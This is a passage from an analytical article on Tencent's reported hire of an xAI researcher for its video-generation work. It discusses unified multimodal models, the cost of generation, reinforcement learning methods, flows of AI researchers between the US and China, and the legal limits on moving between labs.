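| 1 | −6 | −4 |
| 3 | +2 | −20 |

With equal weights, the model improves at both tasks, but less than two separate models, which would have improved by 10 and 8 units. If the picture gradient were (2, −2), the two gradients would mostly align, and the shared model would improve more than the separate ones, by 14 and 12 units. The case for a unified model therefore depends on how often the gradients align during training.

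Understanding images and making them are likely to place conflicting demands on a model. To answer a question about a jumping dog, a model benefits from treating all jumping dogs alike and ignoring the shade of the pool tiles, but to draw the scene, it has to choose a shade. A language model also reads text in order and adds one token at a time, while a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step and trains much of the time on images that are mostly noise.

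Zimubang quotes a researcher on K3, presumably the Chinese model Kimi K3, as saying that each additional bit of multimodal data could make the model worse at text, coding or mathematics. If so, the conflict starts before anyone adds diffusion. The remark also counts against native models that only understand pictures, though Zimubang says these have succeeded.

Developers can reduce the conflict by giving each task its own parameters. *UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) joins a language model and a diffusion model as two "experts" in one system. Sharing fewer parameters reduces interference but leaves fewer opportunities for one skill to improve the other.

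### Reading a clip is much cheaper than making one

At 256 tokens a frame and two frames a second, ten seconds of video takes 5,120 tokens. Each attention layer compares about 5,120², or 26 million, pairs of tokens. A minute of video has six times as many tokens and 36 times as many pairs, about 944 million. An hour would take 1.8 million tokens, almost twice what Hy4 can process at once. Hy4 could process about 33 minutes of video at this rate, though Tencent may use more or fewer tokens per frame.

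Making video takes far more computation. A model reads the five-second clip of the dog as 2,560 tokens and processes them once. The original HunyuanVideo processes 118,800 tokens at each of about 50 steps, or 5.9 million in total. Allowing for Hy4's larger number of active parameters, generating the clip takes about 600 times as much computation as reading it, not counting attention.

Zimubang adds that a provider can run dozens of text requests on one chip, while each user of a multimodal generator effectively occupies a whole chip. This describes an interactive world model fairly well, because it has to produce new frames as the user moves. It describes an ordinary video generator less well, because someone who requests a five-second clip can wait in a queue.

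The difference in cost gives Tencent a simple reason to add vision to Hy4 before building a new HunyuanVideo. Yao could have made that choice because chips were scarce, regardless of any views on the role of video in intelligence.

### Can understanding improve generation?

The best evidence for unified models comes from systems that check their own pictures. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that generates a picture, checks it for mistakes, and tries to fix them. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 12 points on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts. The accuracy of its first attempts barely improved, so the gain came from the repairs.

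The training also barely changed the model's ability to tell whether a picture was right. The model could already recognise mistakes but had to learn to fix them. This complicates Zimu AI's explanation of the hire, that generators fail because they don't understand what they draw, since understanding was not the main thing this model lacked. A separate vision-language model could also do the judging, so the result supports combining the two skills more than putting them in one network.

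Jiang and colleagues trained both skills together in *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. Their model improved by an average of 7% on three text-to-image tests and 23% on nine tests of understanding, which shows that the two goals don't always conflict. But the model was trained on both tasks jointly and then on each one separately, and the averages don't separate the effect of the joint training from that of the later stages. They also don't show that a unified model beats two specialised models given the same amount of training.

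According to Zimubang, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance all tried to unify understanding and diffusion after OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, and none succeeded. A researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team said there was basically no known method that worked very well. But the article doesn't define success, and several unified models exist. They can make pictures and answer questions, but it is much less clear whether they do both well enough to replace separate models.

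### What UniRL unifies

Tencent's UniRL, which Pang Tianyu's team released in June 2026, is a practical example of how far unification has gone. (It is unrelated to Wang, Zhang and colleagues' system of the same name, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes a third UniRL.) It uses one training loop for language models, image and video generators, and unified models. It generates several outputs, scores them, works out which were better than average, updates the model, and repeats.

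For the dog, it might generate four pictures and check each for a dog, a pool and a jump. If the pictures pass three, two, two and one of these checks, their scores are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. The average is 0.67 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.24. In the common method GRPO, each picture's "advantage" is its distance from the average divided by the standard deviation:

A = (score − average) / standard deviation

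The advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the choices behind the first picture more likely and those behind the last less likely. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes AlphaGRPO, which scores pictures with simple questions like these. It uses one shared advantage to train both the text and the picture parts of a unified model.

The update still depends on the type of model. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so training can raise the probabilities of the tokens in a good answer. A standard diffusion model has no such probabilities, because the starting noise determines every later step. A common solution is to add a little new noise at each step, which gives each possible next step a probability that training can change.

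*UniRL* therefore has separate algorithms for diffusion and autoregressive models. Tencent has unified the training software more than the models. Of the 25 models in *UniRL*'s October table, 14 only generate pictures or video, and four are unified. HunyuanImage 3.0 is one of those four, but the table lists for it only tasks that produce a picture. For two of the other unified models, the table lists answering questions about pictures.

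UniRL is also evidence that work on generators continued after the July merger. Its October version added 12 groups of models, and the developers planned more algorithms for both versions of HunyuanVideo. But Pang left soon afterwards, so the plan is a poor guide to what Tencent will do.

### What Li, Liang and Yao have said

Zimu AI interprets the hire as part of a disagreement about which research will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In its headline, Zimu AI says Tencent is moving closer to DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and away from Fei-Fei Li (李飞飞).

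Li created ImageNet, the dataset that helped start modern image recognition, and co-founded World Labs, which builds world models. In the essay *From Words to Worlds*, Li calls spatial intelligence "the frontier beyond language". Spatial intelligence means understanding where things are, how they move and what happens when someone acts on them. Li writes that leading multimodal language models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that world models are the way to fix this.

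Li considers ordinary video generators less important. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li divides world models into renderers, which produce pixels for people to look at; simulators, which produce a usable model of the scene; and planners, which choose actions. Li considers simulators the most important. Renderers make beautiful pictures, but Li writes that they "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot".

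HunyuanVideo is a renderer in these terms, while HY-World, which builds 3D scenes, is closer to a simulator. Tencent could therefore spend less on HunyuanVideo and still follow Li's advice. Li also has a commercial interest in this view because World Labs sells tools for making 3D worlds. In September 2026, World Labs announced it was joining the chipmaker AMD, according to its *Research & Insights*.

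Liang takes the opposite view of world models. Zimu AI quotes Liang as telling an investor that DeepSeek works only on the main line of AGI, which Liang described as GPT, chain of thought (working through a problem in steps) and agents. Liang added that 3D, video generation and world models have little to do with it. The article gives no date or occasion for the quotation. It may be a paraphrase, because the same outlet's November article words it differently and adds that DeepSeek will not do such work. Liang does not reject models that understand pictures in either version.

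Yao has most emphasized agents and context, which is the information a model receives with a task. At a Tencent Cloud event on June 5, Yao said context would matter more than the number of parameters in the next stage of AI, according to Zimu AI. Yao also built two tests, CL-bench and CL-bench Life, that check whether a model can find an answer in the material it is given instead of relying on what it learned in training.

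But Yao also spoke favourably about multimodal AI at the same event. Deng (2026) reported in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* that Yao said coding agents would become more important but "there are trillion-dollar markets yet to be filled". Yao gave multimodal AI and embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots) as examples of what was emerging. Zimu AI leaves this out. It also cites nothing Yao has said about Li or Liang, so its claim that Yao agrees with Liang is an inference from Yao's interest in agents.

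The disagreement also doesn't divide neatly into two sides, because someone can reject video generation as a path to intelligence and still think world models are essential. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a start-up, wants world models that let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). His preferred method, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what will happen without drawing pixels.

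### Does the hire put Yao on Liang's side?

The merger and Hy4 are the best evidence for Zimu AI's reading. The merger put every multimodal team under the person responsible for language models, and Tencent's main model gained vision a little over three months later. Zimu AI also guessed in August that better visual understanding would help Tencent's models operate computer programs, because an agent has to recognise what is on the screen before it can click. This was a good prediction about the product, since Tencent added both abilities to Hy4 in November. The additions are weaker evidence of Yao's views on generation, because Tencent needed to catch up with competing models that already had vision.

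Lin's reported title is the biggest problem for the idea that Tencent is turning from making images to understanding them. If Yao agreed with Liang that video generation was a distraction, Tencent would have little reason to recruit someone from xAI to run the algorithms for it. Zimu AI's explanation is that Tencent hired Lin to give its generators better understanding, but that would still be an investment in generation, which Liang says DeepSeek won't do.

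Tencent's generators also already depended on understanding. A video generator has to turn the prompt into numbers, and earlier ones often used either CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, or T5, the language model in VX2TEXT. In December 2024, long before Yao took over, Tencent wrote that HunyuanVideo instead uses a multimodal language model, because such a model connects words with pictures better than T5 does and makes it easier for the generator to follow instructions. A specialist in vision and language would have had useful work to do on HunyuanVideo under either strategy.

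A month before the news about Lin, 36Kr interpreted the changes at Hunyuan in almost the opposite way. In the English version of that article, Cheng describes an "apparent shift away from multimodal understanding" and reports that Hu Han's old research group might turn to world models. A multimodal researcher told 36Kr that models could already recognise text, images and video with more than 85% accuracy, but that reasoning about the content was still difficult and also required a better language model. A product manager for Yuanbao said that nobody would pay for image recognition when so many free tools existed, but that people would pay for help with documents, presentations and research.

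These comments fit Hy4 quite well. If visual reasoning depends on the language model, it makes sense to stop treating understanding as a separate field and build it into the model that runs the office assistant. Tencent could then be doing less independent research on understanding while making it more important in its products. The comments don't support Zimu AI's idea that Yao was turning away from world models.

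Tencent was still releasing such models in July, when *Hy Embodied RxBrain 1.0* (2026) came out. Hunyuan developed it with Tencent's robotics laboratory and another laboratory. It combines understanding, generation and prediction in one model, which answers questions about images and video and generates the next few frames predicted to follow an action. Its development must have started before the merger, so it can't show what Yao decided afterwards, but it makes a company-wide turn towards Liang's position less likely.

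Zimu AI also suggests that Yao may have picked up a language-first approach at OpenAI. OpenAI's record only weakly supports this, because the company worked extensively on image generation and released the video generator Sora.

The hire is poor evidence about Tencent's strategy. Zhong had just left the top job in image and video generation, and Tencent needed someone to run that work whether it wanted to expand it or only maintain it. Recruiting from a leading American laboratory is slight evidence that it wants to expand. Zimu AI is probably right that language models and agents come first for Yao, but Yao's public statements already showed this, and Lin's appointment doesn't show that Yao has given up on generation.

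### VX2TEXT and DeepSeek-OCR work in opposite directions

Zimu AI finds a technical link between Lin and Liang by comparing VX2TEXT with DeepSeek-OCR. DeepSeek-OCR aims to reduce the computation needed to process long documents. It renders the text as an image, compresses the image into a small number of visual tokens with a vision encoder, and uses a language model to turn those tokens back into text.

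If a page contains 1,000 text tokens and its picture needs only 100 visual tokens, a model that reads the picture processes a tenth as many tokens and compares a hundredth as many pairs of tokens. This helps only if the language model can recover the original words, so the encoder has to preserve almost everything on the page.

Lin and colleagues wanted to use a language model's knowledge of words to interpret video, so VX2TEXT reduces video to a few words and discards nearly everything else. DeepSeek-OCR turns words into a picture to fit more of them into a language model.

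Both systems pass information from another medium to a language model, as every vision-language model does. Yao's interest in long contexts would be a better reason for Tencent to study DeepSeek-OCR than anything in Lin's 2021 paper. No source reports that Tencent has adopted the technique or that Lin has worked on it.

### Are large companies losing interest in generation?

By November, Zimubang was arguing that large companies in general were losing interest in multimodal generation. It compares generation to a financial option, where a small payment buys the chance of a large gain. Companies that keep paying for generation will benefit if AGI turns out to need it, and will lose what they spent if it doesn't. Zimubang thinks more and more people expect that AGI won't need it.

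Its best example is the Sora app, which OpenAI said it would close about six months after launching it. Zimubang cites foreign media reports that the service cost $1 million a day in computing while the number of users was falling. Six months at that rate comes to about $180 million. xAI's decision to lay off most of the Imagine team, also in November, suggests the same thing.

The evidence from China is weaker. Zimubang cites ByteDance's August reorganisation, but that affected a team that worked on understanding. Zhou Chang, who ran multimodal work at ByteDance, left to start a physical AI company backed by a leading investment fund, so investors at least had not lost interest in AI that deals with the physical world. Zimubang also acknowledges that ByteDance earns good revenue from Seedance. That revenue can justify keeping the product even if it contributes nothing to AGI.

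The article also points out that recent models from DeepSeek and the makers of GLM improved through post-training without any added vision. These gains show that developers can still improve language models without pictures, which few people would dispute, but they don't show that video generation has no value.

Tencent was probably losing interest in some kinds of generation. Zimubang reports that after the company's second-quarter earnings call, Tencent gave WorkBuddy priority for resources over other new AI products. But pulling back from generation could lose Tencent users. By January, outside developers had built 3,000 models from Hunyuan's image and video generators, and users had downloaded the video models more than five million times and the 3D models more than three million times. Three weeks after Zimubang's article appeared, Tencent released Hy3D 3.6, so any loss of interest did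 not extend to the generator its games business could use most directly.

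## How much can one researcher carry from one lab to another?

Few Chinese AI researchers who settled in the United States have gone back. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks 100 researchers who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, were working at American universities and companies in 2019, and had a paper that year at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three worked elsewhere.

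Ten out of 100 in six years is about 1.7% a year, but the sample is small, so the true six-year figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Moves like the one reported for Lin are rarer, as only two of the ten took leading jobs at large technology companies. Five became professors and two founded start-ups.

The rate may have risen since. More than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for jobs in China in 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). But that count covers all of science, and its latest example is an expert in semiconductor quality control.

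### What the larger surveys count

A much larger survey seems to point the other way. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS in 2025. They compared the country where each person took a first degree with the country where that person now works, and set the results beside a smaller survey from 2022:

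| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of all researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of all researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| People with a Chinese first degree working in the United States, for each person with an American one working in China | 46 | 30 |

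Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures come from the same comparison of degrees and jobs, so they include people who moved in earlier years, such as someone who left Beijing for Stanford in 2008. About 13% of the researchers took a first degree in the United States and 34% work there. The difference, 21% of roughly 10,300 people, is about 2,160, close to the published gain.

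The rise from 57% to 69% has a similar limitation. A Tsinghua graduate who goes to Columbia, Google and xAI and then joins Tencent counts as a Chinese graduate working in China, just like someone who never left. Ma and Yang think more people are staying in China from the start, because jobs there are plentiful and American visas are harder to get. They are probably right, since Sheehan and Zhuang found so few people returning.

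The "one" in the ratio of 30 to one is a researcher with an American first degree who works in China, so Lin would not count towards it. News reports have also misread this ratio. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the "one" as a researcher who moved from the United States to China.

The Economist reached a similar result for where researchers began their studies. In a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, 51% of the authors had started in China, up from 29% in 2019. (The percentages come from 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026).) Both teams used one conference and the method of the same defunct think tank, MacroPolo, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

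All of these surveys are also likely to miss people in Lin's position, because they sample people who have published recently, and researchers who train commercial models often stop publishing. The latest dated paper on Lin's web page is from 2023. The NeurIPS data would not record the move of a Gemini or Grok engineer who has not published for three years.

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart avoided part of this problem by starting with a single Chinese company. In a study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, they looked up the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had never worked or studied outside China. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. That figure doesn't measure the share of emigrants who return, because everyone in the study had written a paper for a Chinese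 company.

### Moves in both directions

China still sends far more researchers abroad than it gets back. If 31% of the people with Chinese first degrees in Ma and Yang's survey work abroad, that is about 1,800 people in the sample alone. The best-known is He Kaiming, who studied at Tsinghua and took a doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, he and three colleagues developed ResNet, a design that made very deep neural networks trainable. He now has a permanent post at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Hunyuan's former pre-training chief Yao Xingcheng reportedly also moved abroad in July 2026, a month before the news about Lin.

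Of the well-documented moves, Wu Yonghui's is the closest match to Lin's. Wu spent 17 years at Google, where he became a vice president and was one of the main researchers on Gemini. In early 2025, The Information reported that Wu had joined ByteDance to help lead its AI research and answered directly to its chief executive, Liang Rubo. Two ByteDance employees confirmed this, while the report about Lin relies on a single unnamed tip.

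The two hires differ in seniority. Someone who reports to the chief executive can decide which projects get chips and people. By Yang's account, Lin spent less than two years at Google and ten months at xAI, and now leads the algorithms for one part of one department. Lin could improve how Tencent trains a video generator, but others will decide whether to train a large one.

Yang Zhilin had a different kind of influence, as a founder. Yang finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, after internships at Google and Meta, and turned down Apple to return to China, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Sheehan and Zhuang date the return to 2023, when Yang founded the start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked alongside the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic. This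 is the best example of a single returnee having a large effect, but it is unusual because Yang chose the staff, strategy and investors as well as the methods.

ByteDance may be Tencent's most important source of experienced people. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed research group in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. They include Xiao Xuefeng, who ran Seed's visual AI platform, and Feng Jiashi, who led its research on visual foundation models. These 30 people probably know more about how to catch up with Seedance than a recruit from xAI does.

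ChinaTechNews also writes that Feng now heads Tencent's multimodal team, which conflicts with the September reports that Tian had the job. Feng may lead a group under Tian, Tencent may have changed the leadership again, or the summary may be loosely worded. This makes Lin's place in the organisation even less certain.

### Pay, visas and other reasons to move

Top specialists in China can earn 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million, according to Tech Planet. Companies pay this much because demand for people with specialised skills far exceeds supply, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI Talent Race* (2026).

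Su, an analyst at the research firm EIU, calls such packages outliers in the same article. Meta's reported $300 million over four years, among the highest American offers, comes to $75 million a year, about 27 times the top Chinese figure. Stan (2026) notes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to keep them.

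American visa policy pushes some people out. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers. A lab that pays a researcher millions can afford the fee, but it could deter companies from hiring recent graduates. Sheehan and Zhuang describe longer-standing problems, including slow visa renewals and customs officers who searched researchers' devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

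China has meanwhile become more attractive to researchers. Ten years ago it offered few chances to work on the most advanced AI, but now Chinese researchers can do that work there in their first language. The government has introduced a visa for scientists and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

Any of this could have influenced Lin, or none of it. No source gives Lin's citizenship, immigration status or pay at either company.

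### What fits in one person's head

Researchers who change jobs have to leave behind the code, the training data and the weights. They also lose the computing cluster and the colleagues who kept it running. They keep their experience, much of which nobody has written down. Economists call this tacit knowledge.

In the dog and pool example, an experienced researcher might know which clips to throw out before training, how much weight to give errors in the sound, and which early fluctuations in the error curve mean a run will fail. Published reports rarely include such details. They describe the design that worked and omit most of the failed attempts.

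Knowing what failed can save a lot of computing. Suppose a team has ten plausible ways to combine sound and picture, and only one works. If the team tries them in random order, it needs (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 tests on average. A recruit who can rule out seven of the failures leaves three candidates, which take an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 tests. If each test uses 256 chips for a week, or about 43,000 chip-hours, the recruit saves about 150,000 chip-hours on one decision.

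The saving depends on how similar the two labs are. A method that fails at one company because of its data or chips can work well at another, and a confident recruit may wrongly rule it out. Google trains Gemini on chips it designed, so some of what Lin learned there may not apply at Tencent. The knowledge also goes out of date. According to Yang's dates, Lin left Google in October 2025, before ByteDance and others made their breakthroughs in generating sound and picture together.

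Researchers also bring contacts. They know who solved a particular problem and whether that person is unhappy at work. No report names anyone who followed Lin to Tencent.

Political tension may affect tacit knowledge more than published research. In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, predicts that elite researchers will still find ways to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li says that "the tacit layer" will stop moving.

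### Can anyone measure the effect of a hire?

Research on other industries suggests that hiring transfers knowledge. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, used patents to follow engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when their expertise was far from the new employer's and when they worked outside its core technology. Both conditions fit Lin fairly well, since Tencent's generators lag behind and Yao's priority is language models. But patents reveal little about AI training methods, which companies mostly keep secret.

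Measuring how much one person matters is harder, because companies choose whom to hire and when. Times Higher Education notes that academics who return to China are often among the strongest researchers. If their new departments then improve, the returnees may be the reason, or the departments may have already been growing and so could afford to hire them.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) avoided this problem in *Superstar Extinction* by studying 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly, since nobody chooses the timing of such a death. Afterwards, the scientists' collaborators published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. The effect is moderate, and it concerns the loss of a star in academic biology rather than the arrival of a manager at a technology company.

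Wu arrived at ByteDance in early 2025, and by August 2026 the company had released Seedance 2.0 and 2.5. Wu may have helped, but so may ByteDance's enormous resources and its large team of video raters, so the timing proves little. Seed also lost many specialists during roughly the same period, and nobody knows how good the models would have been if those specialists had stayed.

Lin's effect would be even harder to isolate. Around the time of the reported hire, Tencent merged two departments, promoted Tian, recruited from ByteDance and sharply increased its capital spending. If the next HunyuanVideo is excellent, any of these changes could have contributed, and no one can observe what Tencent would have produced with the same changes but without Lin.

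### What the law lets a researcher take

California voids almost all non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. No source gives Lin's work location, but if Lin worked for xAI in California, xAI probably could not have used such an agreement to block the move.

Chinese law lets employers impose non-competes on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality for up to two years after they leave. The employer has to pay its former staff during that time. Lin could therefore find it harder to leave Tencent for a Chinese competitor than to leave xAI for Tencent.

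Both countries protect trade secrets, regardless of any contract terms on competition. Under American federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that the weights of advanced models and the private methods used to train them easily meet this definition.

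That makes the boundary awkward for researchers. They may use their general skill anywhere, but a specific unpublished recipe can be a secret even if they only remember it. A list of failed experiments can be a secret too, and that is the kind of knowledge that saved 150,000 chip-hours in the example above. A researcher who says "I wouldn't try that" may be drawing on ordinary judgement or on a former employer's secret results, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

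American export controls add another limit. They cover certain listed goods and the technical knowledge needed to develop or make them. Explaining such knowledge to someone in China can count as an export, and so can explaining it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Published research is generally exempt, so Lin could discuss VX2TEXT with anyone. Whether the controls cover an unpublished training method depends on the method's details and on rules that change often.

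### xAI's lawsuits over a former engineer

xAI has taken departures to court. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita F. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. The judge wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and pointed only to eight employees who had left at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

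The revised suit focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. On June 15, the judge dismissed it "with prejudice", so xAI cannot file the same claims again. The South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew of any such disclosure.

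xAI's separate case against Xuechen Li personally is a different matter, and the June ruling did not decide it. xAI has tried to stop the engineer from sharing information about Grok and other technology. Xuechen Li denies wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026), and no final ruling in that case has come to light.

The OpenAI decisions suggest that a company does not become liable just by hiring several people from a competitor. The former employer has to connect the new one to misconduct. No source accuses Lin of taking anything from xAI or any earlier employer, and there is no sign of a lawsuit over the move.

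### New limits on leaving China

The Chinese government tightened its travel rules soon after Lin's reported arrival. Regulations it announced in July 2026, which took effect on September 15, allow it to stop citizens from leaving if they violate technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) connects the regulations to official concern about losing technology. In April, China had blocked Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots.

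Chinese officials say ordinary travellers have nothing to fear from the new exit-entry rules, according to the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official, said the rules give border authorities more discretion. Informal limits may matter more to AI researchers. Beijing had reportedly already kept senior AI engineers from travelling abroad because it feared Western companies would recruit them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

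A researcher who moves to China may therefore find returning to an American laboratory harder than leaving one, which could discourage some people from going. Whether this affects Lin depends on Lin's citizenship and how officials apply the rules.

### People or computing power?

One reason to think a single researcher can bring a lot to a new lab is that few people have the relevant experience. A recruiter told Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to spend heavily on pre-training, so few researchers there have trained a model at the largest scale. Someone who has worked on Gemini and Grok has seen problems that appear only at that scale. Returnees have also had an outsized influence. Yang Zhilin was one of ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and his company, Moonshot, now competes with the best American labs.

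Chinese models have come close to American ones even though Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips. A report summarised by Fudan University puts the difference between the two countries' best models in 2026 at about 2.7%. If computing power alone determined performance, the difference should be much larger.

But returnees may not be the reason the gap is narrow. More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had never worked or studied abroad. Johnston and Zegart point out that the 80 authors with American experience were the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations each. That average is not directly comparable to the whole pool's median of 681, because a few famous papers can pull an average far above a median. Citations also measure a researcher's reputation better than their contribution to a model.

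The case for computing power is that good ideas spread anyway, through papers, open models and job changes, while chips do not. A simple way to compare the two is to multiply a lab's computing power by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose one lab has 100 units of computing power and another has 20, with equally good methods. A recruit who makes the second lab's training 30% more efficient raises its effective total to 26, which cuts the first lab's advantage from 5 times to 3.8 times. The second lab would need seven such improvements to overtake the first, even if the first made none in the meantime. The first would probably make more improvements than the second, because it can run more experiments.

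xAI is a useful counterexample, because its coding tools fell behind despite its huge computing cluster. A laboratory needs both, and which one matters more depends on which it lacks.

Tencent's video team is probably limited more by chips than by ideas. It has published competitive designs, can study its rivals' open models, and has now recruited people who know ByteDance's methods. But the team has to compete with Hy4 and WorkBuddy for chips. Lin's experience could help it get more out of each training run, and would be most valuable if Yao allows enough runs to use it.
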